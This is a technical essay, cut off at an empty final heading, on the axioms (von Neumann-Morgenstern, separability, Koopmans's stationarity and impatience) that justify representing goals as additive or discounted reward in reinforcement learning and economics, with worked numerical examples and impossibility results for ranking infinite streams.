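# Which Axioms About Preferences Over Futures Justify Additive Reward

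## Goals as sums of reward, and what a representation theorem shows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical signal, the reward, as it can. The person who sets up the problem uses the reward to express a goal. A chess program, for example, gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and it tries to maximize its expected total. This method assumes that a sum of numbers, one per step, can represent whatever the person wanted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is the claim that it always can. Economists had already spent decades studying a similar question about people, which is when adding up the value of each year's consumption gives the right ranking of whole streams of consumption. Both fields have answered with axioms, which are conditions on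 someone's preferences over whole futures, and with theorems that connect the axioms to the sum.

### Rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook of the field, divides every reinforcement learning problem into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. The environment includes the machinery that computes the reward, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. At each time step, the agent observes its situation and acts, and then a reward and a new situation follow. A history is the ordered record of what the agent observed and did.

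The book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. The rewards specify what the designer wants but not how the robot should achieve it. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

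Suppose the robot collects two cans in the first step, none in the second and three in the third, and then stops. Its rewards are 2, 0 and 3. The return is the total that the agent tries to maximize, and in the simplest case it is the plain sum, here 5. More often, later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of everything after the current step:

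G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃

With γ = 0.9 the return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.43. A second plan brings in four cans at once and nothing afterwards, for a return of 4 whatever the discount factor. At 0.9 the first plan wins. At 0.5 its return drops to 2.75 and the second plan wins, so whoever picks the discount factor has already made a choice about what to want. (The book's name for γ is the discount rate. Economists use that name for a different number ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so that a factor of 0.9 goes with a rate of about 11 percent.)

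Working backwards gives the same answer. The last step is worth 3, the last two are worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and all three are worth 2 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 4.43. In general, G = R + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step onwards. Many learning algorithms rely on this relation. It also contains the strong assumption that what happens now adds its own reward to the total value and does not affect which continuation is better.

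### Preferences over futures and over lotteries

A person can rank futures without numbers, by preferring one to another, and the numbers assigned to futures have to match that ranking. A preference relation records, for any futures A and B, whether the person finds A at least as good as B. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, the person strictly prefers A to B. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent between them.

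Comparisons between guaranteed futures are not enough, because an agent can rarely choose its future outright. The can robot chooses a policy (a way of behaving), but its battery may or may not last. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each history, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery, a probability distribution over futures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a goal as a preference relation over lotteries over finite histories.

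Two lotteries also combine into a third. In an example from Li (2025), *From Axioms to Algorithms*, one lottery yields three prizes with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another yields them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Someone who plays the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 in effect faces a single lottery with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries. The theorem assumes four conditions, called the vNM axioms.

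Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Being indifferent between an apple and a banana counts as a comparison, but having no view does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it seems reasonable to have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

Transitivity means that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The usual defense is the money pump argument. A person who accepts the first two comparisons but strictly prefers A to C should be willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little money to trade C for A, which leaves them with A again and less money.

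Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked bad, middling and good, the person finds some gamble between the bad one and the good one exactly as attractive as the middling one for sure. The many people who object that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

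Independence means that a preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same probability. For example, a person who prefers an apple to a banana is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. The first coin gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads is.

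The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, with one number for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The utilities come from the preferences. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff. Let u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. By continuity, the person is indifferent between Bangkok and some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. By independence, the person is also indifferent to replacing Bangkok with this gamble in any lottery. A fair coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff is therefore as good as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a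 1/8 chance of Amsterdam, and its expected utility is also 7/8. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in the same way to a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the person prefers whichever gives the higher chance of Cardiff.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4 and every ranking stays the same. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude from this that in reinforcement learning, a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the rewards together express.

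### What follows from a representation theorem

The vNM theorem is a representation theorem, meaning it proves that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a formula of a given form ranks the options the same way. If someone's preferences obey the axioms, some choice of numbers in the formula reproduces all their rankings. If no choice of numbers does, the preferences violate at least one axiom. People who have adopted a formula out of habit or convenience can therefore examine it by checking the axioms against cases one at a time.

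An agent whose choices fit the formula in such a theorem may be following a habit or a table of rules, and may never compute an expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is not one. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as a real maximizer of expected utility. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg are writing about theorems that derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but the same point holds when the probabilities come with the lottery.

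Many economists are untroubled by this. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, separate the story of a model from its predictions and argue that the story need not be literally true for the model to be useful. A model in which people buy house insurance because they dislike risk may also predict their car and boat insurance well, so it can be worth keeping even if the same people sometimes play poker with friends. This seems largely right for prediction. Omissions matter more when a designer makes the formula a machine's objective, because the machine then has no reason to take account of anything the formula leaves out.

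The theorem also doesn't show that people ought to obey the axioms. An argument that people ought to act as if they maximized expected utility must assume that their preferences ought to obey the axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg observe that the "as if" conclusion adds nothing to that premise. The axioms need a separate defense, and the best-known difficulties are in defending independence.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that violates independence. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the remaining one. In the second choice, those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, so one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays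 $2,500 on 33. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance at $2,500 in the second. The choices differ only in the 66 tickets, which pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not matter. Whether these people are making a mistake or the axiom is too strict, no utility function over the dollar prizes fits both answers.

### From one number per history to a sum over steps

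When the outcomes are whole histories, the vNM theorem gives one number u(h) for each history h. Expected utility adds these numbers across possible histories, weighted by probability, not across time steps. A history's value could depend entirely on how it ends, or on a pattern visible only across many steps. So it seems that someone can accept all four axioms without accepting additive reward.

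There is a cheap way to get the sum anyway. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

Suppose utility is 0 at the start, 3 after one step, 1 after two steps and 6 after three. If each reward is the change in utility at that step, the rewards are 3, −2 and 5, which add up to the final utility of 6. The intermediate utilities cancel for any utility function u that assigns 0 to the empty history. So a sum of undiscounted rewards can express the goal of anyone who obeys the vNM axioms.

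This reward depends on the entire past, so computing it generally requires a complete memory of the history. Bowling and colleagues note that this may be beyond any agent or observer with limited resources. Defining reward this way also saves the designer no work, since the designer must know the utility of every history before writing the rewards down. The claim that a goal is a sum of rewards could turn out false only if it is about some simpler kind of reward.

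The simpler kind is the Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. It is named after the Markov property, which Sutton and Barto define for states, or descriptions of the agent's present situation. A state has the property if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. Similarly, the latest step includes everything that determines how much Markov reward it earns. A month of dinners chosen from ten dishes has 10³⁰ possible histories, but a Markov reward over single dinners needs only ten numbers. A Markov reward also makes the relation G = R + γG′ usable, because the agent can value what comes next without considering the past. Later theorems add axioms to the four to establish which preferences a Markov reward can express.

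Some ordinary preferences cannot be represented as sums of reward. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses the choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant as an example. Over two evenings, a diner who wants variety might prefer Italian then Thai to Italian twice, and Thai then Italian to Thai twice. If an Italian evening has reward r(I) and a Thai evening has reward r(T), the first preference requires r(T) > r(I), because both futures begin with Italian and that evening's reward cancels. Both futures in the second comparison begin with Thai, so that preference requires r(I) > r(T). No two numbers satisfy both requirements. Discounting does not help, even if the discount factor depends on the first dinner, because within each comparison it scales both second-evening rewards equally and cannot reverse their order.

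Her preferences can satisfy all four vNM axioms. They do if she gives a pair of evenings utility 1 when the dinners differ and 0 when they match, and ranks lotteries by expected utility. A history-dependent reward also works if it gives 1 for any evening on which the dinner differs from the night before. She could make that reward Markov by counting last night's dinner as part of tonight's step, though a diner who dislikes repeating a dish within a month would have to include a month of dinners. The economist Paul Samuelson, who introduced the discounted sum in 1937, acknowledged the difficulty in 1952. Frederick and colleagues quote his remark that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect how he trades off wine against milk today.

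## 1937 to 1972: how separability and stationarity produce a discounted sum

Samuelson published the discounted sum in 1937, in a five-page article about a different problem, how to measure how much satisfaction people get from income (Fievet, 2021, *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*). Choices between baskets of goods show which basket a person ranks higher, but not by how much. Samuelson proposed to find this out by watching how someone spreads a fixed sum of money over time.

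Suppose the person spends at the rate x(t) at time t, and chooses the whole path to maximize

J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt

Here U(x) is the satisfaction from spending at the rate x, π is the person's discount rate, and b is the end of the period. This is the return G in continuous time, with e^(−π) as the discount factor for one unit of time. Unspent money earns interest at a rate r. If r equals π, the interest exactly offsets the discounting and the person spends at a constant rate. An experimenter could therefore find π by varying the interest rate until spending stays constant. At any other interest rate, spending rises or falls over time, and the experimenter could infer the shape of U from how it changes.

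The measurement depends on addition, because adding utilities makes their sizes matter. Without discounting, a stream with utilities 0 and 9 has a higher total than one with utilities 4 and 4, 9 against 8. Taking the square root of each utility keeps the order of single periods, but the totals become 3 and 4, so the second stream now ranks higher. Only a change of zero point or unit preserves every comparison of streams, as with the utilities in the vNM theorem.

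Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximize such an integral, in a remark quoted by Fievet, and wrote that the "serious limitations" of the analysis almost certainly spoil it even as theory. He also denied any connection between this utility and welfare. Since nobody had tested the formula, Frederick and colleagues attribute its success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest. Samuelson treated additivity as an axiom that no observation could refute, but later theorems showed which choices would refute it.

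### Separability and the additive form

Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives the example of a commuter who prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of gasoline, but prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her preference between the vehicles depends on how much gasoline she has, even though that amount is the same in both options. Preferences are separable on a group of goods if the person's ranking of bundles from that group does not depend on the quantities of the other goods, when those quantities are the same for every bundle being compared.

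The same definition applies to periods. Someone's preferences are separable on the years 2030 and 2031 if her ranking of what happens in those two years doesn't depend on which outcomes she holds fixed in the other years.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that separability is what addition needs. Suppose that a continuous utility function represents someone's preferences over streams of T periods and that at least three of the periods matter, in the sense that a change in that period alone can make a stream better or worse. Then her preferences are separable on every set of periods exactly when some functions v₁, …, v_T represent them as a sum:

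U(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + v_T(x_T)

A ranking of streams by a sum over periods is separable, because the periods that two streams share contribute the same amount to both totals and cancel. It is harder to prove that separability, a condition on rankings alone, guarantees that such a sum exists. This theorem is not specific to time. *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025) applies it to a trader who cares both about goods and about whom she trades with.

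Two periods are not enough. Let U = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², a function in Bergstrom's notes. More is always better in either period, so each period is separable. The person is indifferent between (1, 1) and (3, 0), which both have utility 3, and between (3, 2) and (8, 1), which both have utility 17. If her utility were a sum, these two facts would give

v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0)

v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1)

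Adding the equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0). She would then have to be indifferent between (1, 2) and (8, 0), but their utilities are 7 and 8. With two periods, additivity therefore needs this cancellation property as an extra axiom. With three or more, separability on pairs of periods makes the extra axiom unnecessary.

For a stream of ten periods, Debreu's condition requires preferences to be separable on all 1,022 sets of periods that are neither empty nor the whole stream. The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough. Suppose preferences are separable on two sets that overlap without either containing the other, and every period matters. Then preferences are also separable on the union of the sets, their intersection, the part of each set outside the other, and those two parts combined. For example,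 separability on {1, 2} and {2, 3} implies separability on {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. For the ten periods, separability on the nine pairs of neighboring periods implies separability on all 1,022 sets.

The theorem requires strict separability, meaning that changing the other periods can neither reverse a strict preference nor turn it into indifference. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples where the theorem fails under a weaker condition that rules out only reversals. Someone who judges a stream only by its worst period satisfies the weaker condition. She prefers 2 to 1 in the first period if she gets 5 in all the others, but she is indifferent if one of the others is 0, so no sum represents her preferences.

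Debreu's sum also lets every period have its own function, so the value of a good dinner could change from week to week in any pattern. Replacing these functions with a single function u, weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on, requires a condition that connects the periods, which Tjalling Koopmans supplied.

### Koopmans's five postulates

In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) wanted to show that simple postulates about infinite consumption streams logically imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. He assumed that a function U assigns a utility to every stream and placed five conditions on U, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes.

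The first is continuity: a slight change to a stream changes its utility only slightly.

The second, sensitivity, requires that some change in the first period alone affects utility. This excludes people who care only about the long run. The HET Website gives it an ethical reading, in which each period is a generation. Without sensitivity, a planner might let the first generation starve for the sake of a permanent improvement, on the grounds that one generation out of infinitely many is negligible.

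The third is non-complementarity. A preference between two first-period outcomes does not depend on which continuation follows both, and a preference between two continuations does not depend on which first-period outcome precedes both.

The fourth postulate, stationarity, says that if two streams begin with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral candidate who is indifferent between two job offers. One university pays 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. A new law then delays the start of the academic year by a month and gives every newly hired professor 7 for that month. Stationarity requires the candidate to remain indifferent. The condition compares plans that she judges on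 the same day, so it does not by itself prevent her from changing her mind once the month has passed.

The fifth postulate is that there is a best stream and a worst one.

The diner who wants variety violates both the third and fourth axioms. Assuming all later dinners are the same, she prefers Thai to Italian on the second evening if the first was Italian, and Italian to Thai if the first was Thai. If removing the shared first evening left her preferences unchanged, she would have to prefer each dinner to the other. Koopmans knew that people are like this. In a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote, he wrote that one "cannot claim a high degree of realism" for non-complementarity, because he saw no clear reason why goods in different periods could not complement each other. His theorem nevertheless made the discounted sum look better founded. Frederick and colleagues call the axioms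 "superficially plausible" and complain that economists largely ignored his technical point.

### What the postulates give: recursion

The 1960 postulates don't actually imply a discounted sum. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, prove that they give a weaker form:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = W(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

In recursive utility, the function u assigns a number to the first period's outcome, and W, which Becker and Boyd call the aggregator, combines that number with the utility of everything afterwards. The discounted sum is the special case W = u(x₁) + γU(rest), which has the same form as G = R + γG′.

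The proof takes any continuation as a reference and defines u(c) as the utility of the stream that starts with c and goes on with the reference. If two outcomes have the same u, the person is indifferent between them when the reference follows. By non-complementarity, she is then indifferent whatever follows, so the first outcome affects total utility only through u(x₁). If two continuations have the same utility, stationarity makes her indifferent between them after any shared first outcome, so the continuation affects total utility only through its own utility. Total utility is therefore a function of these two numbers, and W is that function.

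Nothing here makes W an addition. Suppose that a year can be of three kinds, A, B or Z, and that the value of a stream is

V = u(c) + b(c) × (value of the rest)

where c is the first year's kind. Year A has u = 1 and b = 0.8, year B has u = 1.4 and b = 0.5, and year Z has u = 0 and b = 0.5. The discount factor depends on what happens in the year, which makes it a transition-dependent discount. One can think of A as a careful year and B as a reckless one, which is more fun but leaves less of whatever comes next.

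These preferences are stationary. If two streams begin with the same year, u(c) and b(c) are the same for both. Since b(c) is positive, the stream with the better continuation is better overall. We can now compare two careful years with two reckless ones.

If Z follows forever, the rest is worth 0. Then AA is worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 and BB is worth 1.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 2.1, so BB is better.

An endless run of B is worth 2.8, because 1.4 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 2.8. If that run follows, AA is worth 1 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.8 × 2.8) ≈ 3.59 and BB is worth 2.8, so AA is better.

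The preference reverses even though the two streams in each pair are identical from the third year on. A sum cannot reproduce this, even with a different function for each year, because the shared years would add the same amount to both totals. The reversal is understandable, since people have more reason to be careful when they have something to look forward to.

This example violates non-complementarity, because a single year of A is worse than a single year of B when Z follows forever (1 to 1.4) but better when B follows forever (3.24 to 2.8). The recursion therefore depends on stationarity alone. The violation is avoidable, since another example satisfies all five postulates. It uses a form that Becker and Boyd attribute to the economists Larry Epstein and Allan Hynes, in which u(c) = −b(c), so that V = −b(c) + b(c) × (value of the rest). Here b(c) falls smoothly from 0.8 in the worst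 possible year to 0.5 in the best. All values are negative, and a lower b is better in the first year whatever follows.

A person with these preferences compares an uneven plan for the next two years, the best possible year followed by the worst, with an even plan of two middling years (b = 0.6). If the best years follow forever, the continuation is worth −1, and the uneven plan is slightly better, at −1.3 against −1.32. If the worst years follow forever, the continuation is worth −4, and the even plan is better, at −2.4 against −2.5. Her preferences separate the first year from the rest and are stationary and continuous, with a best and a worst stream, but they do not fit a sum because her ranking of the two plans depends on the years that follow.

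The recursive form also allows preferences that violate the postulates. For example, ranking streams by their worst period is recursive, because the minimum of a stream is the smaller of its first outcome and the minimum of the rest. But if two streams share a first period that is worse than every later one, this rule ranks them equally, however much their later outcomes differ. Removing that first period can then turn indifference into a strict preference, which stationarity forbids.

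### The condition that makes it a sum

In 1972, Koopmans added the missing condition, which concerns the first two periods together. If someone prefers one pair of outcomes for today and tomorrow to another pair when both have the same continuation, she also prefers it with any other shared continuation. Both examples in which b depends on consumption violate this condition. Together with stationarity, it turns the recursion into a discounted sum. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), which studies people who do not know the relevant probabilities, adopts the condition, calls it time separability, and notes that together with its other axioms it makes preferences independent of past consumption.

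Koopmans applied his axioms to every conceivable stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded and so limited how much any single period could be worth. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) explains and repairs this flaw.

To see why, let utility be the amount of money received, with γ = 0.5, and consider a stream that pays 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Discounting makes every payment worth 1 today, so the sum is infinite. Any such stream must be better than every stream with a finite sum. Koopmans also assumed that the utilities of all streams fill an interval without gaps, so there must be a point on it where the streams with finite sums end and those with infinite sums begin. A stream with a finite sum at that point would be the best of its kind, but a little more money in the first year would improve it and leave its sum finite.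 A stream with an infinite sum at that point would be the worst of its kind, but a little less money in one year would make it worse and leave its sum infinite. Both cases are impossible, so no stream can have an infinite sum, and only bounded utility ensures this. Koopmans had considered dropping the postulate of a best and a worst stream to admit more cases, but the argument doesn't depend on that postulate, so dropping it would not have helped.

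Bleichrodt and colleagues let the set of streams be smaller. It has to contain every stream that settles on one level of consumption after some period and stays there forever, and it may contain others. Their theorem is that two statements about such a set are equivalent. The first is that there are a continuous function u, not constant, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 such that every stream in the set has a finite discounted sum

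u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

and the person always prefers the stream with the higher sum. The second is that her preferences meet these conditions:

- Weak ordering: they are complete and transitive.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a stream strictly better.
- Ultimate continuity: for each period T, they are continuous over the streams that stay constant after T.
- Constant equivalence: for every stream, some constant stream is exactly as good.
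- Tail robustness: if a stream is better than consuming β forever, it remains better when β replaces everything after a sufficiently late period. The same holds with "worse" in place of "better".
- Initial-tradeoff independence: preferences over the first two periods do not depend on what follows. This is Koopmans's condition of 1972.
- Stationarity: removing a shared first outcome, whatever it is, and moving everything else forward one period leaves a preference unchanged.

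The preferences determine γ completely and determine u except for its zero point and unit. Constant equivalence and tail robustness exclude streams without a finite sum. Both conditions are stated only in terms of preferences, because a condition on discounted utility would assume part of what the theorem is supposed to prove.

### How the proof works

It is easy to check that a discounted sum has all these properties. The proof of the converse starts from the separability of preferences on periods 1 and 2 and extends it.

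Two streams that differ only in periods 2 and 3 share a first outcome. By stationarity, dropping that outcome and moving the rest one period earlier does not change which stream is preferred. The streams now differ only in periods 1 and 2, so by initial-tradeoff independence the preference does not depend on the later outcomes they share. It does not depend on the dropped outcome either, because stationarity holds for every shared first outcome. Preferences are therefore separable on periods 2 and 3. Repeating the argument gives the same result for periods 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and every later neighboring pair. Stationarity also implies that every period matters, because the first one does.

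The neighboring pairs overlap, so Gorman's theorem extends separability to all sets of periods. For streams that become constant after period T, this gives an additive form:

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + V_T(x_T) + R(α)

where α is the constant level after T and R(α) is the value of that whole tail.

At this point each period could still have its own function. Stationarity says that adding the same outcome to the front of every stream leaves their ranking unchanged. Doing so moves each original outcome back one period, so V₂ now applies to the outcome V₁ applied to before, V₃ to the one V₂ applied to, and so on. Two sums that rank all streams identically can differ only in their zero points and in one common unit. With the zero points matched, V₂ must therefore be V₁ multiplied by some positive number γ, V₃ must be V₂ multiplied by the same γ, and so on for every later period. If we write u for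 V₁, the weights on u are 1, γ, γ² and so on.

The constant tail restricts γ to values below 1. A constant stream is one period of α followed by the same stream again, so R(α) = u(α) + γR(α). If γ were 1, u(α) would be 0 for every α and the first period would not matter. Tail robustness excludes values above 1. With γ below 1, R(α) = u(α)/(1 − γ), which equals the infinite discounted sum. Bleichrodt and colleagues then use the two tail conditions to extend the formula to streams that never become constant.

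The argument needs an endless future, as Wakker (1988) points out about Koopmans's version in *Derived strengths of preference relations on coordinates*. Removing the first year from a ten-year stream leaves a nine-year stream, and preferences over ten-year streams do not rank nine-year ones. Bergstrom avoids this problem by moving the shared first outcome to the end of the stream instead of deleting it. Using this version of stationarity and assuming additivity from the start, he derives the same geometric weights for a finite number of periods. These assumptions don't force γ below 1, so he needs impatience as a separate condition.

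Bleichrodt and colleagues say they know of no other preference condition as simple and powerful as stationarity. That power is also a reason for caution. Initial-tradeoff independence concerns only today and tomorrow, but together with stationarity it implies that a trade-off between dinner in week 1 and dinner in week 40 can never depend on dinner in week 20. Anyone who finds that implausible has to reject one of the two conditions, even if each seems reasonable on its own.

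Several economists found it implausible. Becker and Boyd cite John Hicks, who argued in 1965 that how much someone would give up now for more consumption in a later period should depend on what she plans to consume just before and after that period. Irving Fisher had held in 1930 that a person's impatience should vary with the size and shape of her consumption. Under a discounted sum, someone with constant consumption is equally impatient whether she is rich or destitute. This has odd consequences in economic models. A consumer facing a fixed interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless the rate exactly equals her discount rate. If households differ in patience, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital, and the others consume nothing because all their wages go to servicing debt.

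Recursive utility avoids these results by letting impatience depend on consumption, while keeping the step-by-step calculation that makes the discounted sum convenient. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey argued in 1984 that the only reason to study the additive case was that it is easy to analyze. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024), which calls its main tool for recursive preferences the Koopmans operator, describes it as ironic that the people most responsible for popularizing the additive model have also been among its sharpest critics. Recursive preferences first became prominent in the study of asset prices, and economists increasingly use them in other areas.

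## 1960 to 2003: impatience and the problem of endless futures

Before Koopmans, economists mostly treated impatience as a fact about human psychology. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, whose idea Koopmans took up in 1960, had described it as a preference for getting future satisfactions sooner. According to the HET Website, calling impatience a taste is an unsatisfying explanation because tastes in something like toothpaste vary immensely, while everybody seems to have some impatience.

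Koopmans at first wanted only to define impatience precisely. In his account, quoted in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018), he gave his consumer an endless future to avoid complications from aging and death. He then found to his surprise that, with a slightly stronger continuity postulate, impatience followed from conditions that do not mention it.

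### How an endless future produces impatience

An impatient person would rather have the better of two outcomes this year and the worse one next year than the reverse, if the outcomes in all later years are the same. Koopmans's result on impatience covers broad classes of streams of outcomes, but not all of them.

A person can be impatient without having an additive utility. The person in the previous section, who values a stream at −b(c) + b(c) × (value of the rest), is an example. She values the best year followed by the worst at −1.3, and the worst followed by the best at −1.6, if every year after those two is the best. She therefore prefers to have the best year first, and the difference is 0.3 whatever comes afterwards.

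Improving a year far enough in the future must add almost nothing to utility. Suppose each year is either good or bad, and utility runs from 0 for bad years forever to 1 for good years forever. If we start with bad years forever and make them good one at a time, beginning with the first, each change raises utility, but together the changes cannot raise it by more than 1. Fewer than a hundred of them can therefore add more than 0.01 each, and fewer than a million can add more than 0.000001 each.

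In 1964 Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson extended the result from the order of two outcomes to whole streams. They showed that impatient preferences of this kind have a property they called time perspective. On a suitable utility scale, the difference between two streams shrinks when both are delayed a year and given the same first outcome. For example, if utility is the discounted sum of payments with γ = 0.9, a stream that pays 3 every year has a utility 1 higher than a stream that pays 2 in the first year and 3 every year after. The difference falls to 0.9 when both are delayed one year in this way, and to 0.81 after two.

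Tail robustness, one of the conditions in the theorem of Bleichrodt and colleagues, directly requires that the influence of the distant future fade. They describe someone who violates it. She would rather eat cake for any finite number of days and then bread forever than eat only bread, but she prefers bread forever to cake forever. Her preferences fit a formula with a discount factor above 1 and satisfy all the theorem's other conditions.

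### Why equal treatment fails

An undiscounted sum obviously cannot give every endless stream a finite value, because infinitely many equal improvements exceed any bound. Some other rule might still treat all periods alike. It would have to meet two requirements:

- Equal treatment: exchanging the outcomes of any two periods leaves a stream exactly as good. Repeated exchanges extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many periods.
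- Respect for improvements: raising utility in at least one period, without lowering it in any other, makes a stream strictly better.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied rankings that are also continuous, meaning that streams close to each other are close in the ranking. He used two definitions of "close".

Under the first definition, streams are close if they nearly agree over a long enough initial stretch. Moving a single good year later and later gives the streams (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on. Equal treatment makes these streams equally good. They also get closer and closer to a stream of zeros, so continuity makes the zeros at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …). But respect for improvements requires the zeros to be worse than (1, 0, 0, …), so the three axioms conflict.

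This definition arguably already assumes that the far future hardly matters. The second definition avoids that assumption by measuring the distance between two streams as the largest difference in any one period, so improving one year by a given amount moves a stream the same distance whether that year is now or a thousand years away. Diamond's impossibility theorem holds even under this definition. If utility in each period can be anything from 0 to 1, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies equal treatment, respect for improvements and this kind of continuity.

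The following pair of streams shows the conflict:

A = 1; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1; …

B = 0; 1/2, 1; 1/3, 2/3, 1; 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1; …

A is better in the first period and otherwise identical, so A is strictly better. B can be rearranged by moving the 1 at the end of the block of quarters to the first period, shifting the other three values in that block one place later, and putting the displaced 0 in the gap. The block now reads 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, and no period differs from A by more than 1/4. The same rearrangement with the block of thousandths comes within 1/1000 of A. By equal treatment, every rearranged version is exactly as good as B. Since these versions come as close to A as one likes, continuity implies that B is at least as good as A, which contradicts A being strictly better. The argument does not assume that the person can compare all streams, so giving up completeness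 would not by itself avoid the contradiction.

In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no function that assigns a real number to every stream satisfies both equal treatment and respect for improvements, even if continuity is not required. This holds even when each period has only two possible levels, 0 and 1.

To see why, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and match the nth period with the nth fraction. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let A(p) be the stream with a 1 in every period whose fraction is below p and a 0 in the others. Let B(p) be the same stream with one of its 0s raised to 1. B(p) is better, so the function gives it a higher number, leaving a gap between the two numbers. If q is larger than p, A(q) has infinitely many more 1s than A(p). Exchanging two periods in B(p), if necessary, ensures that A(q) is at least as high in every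 period and higher in at least one, so A(q) is better than B(p). The gaps for different values of p therefore do not overlap, and each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such function exists.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both requirements exist. But William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can describe one explicitly, so they can't be used to make choices.

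### Ranking endless futures without discounting

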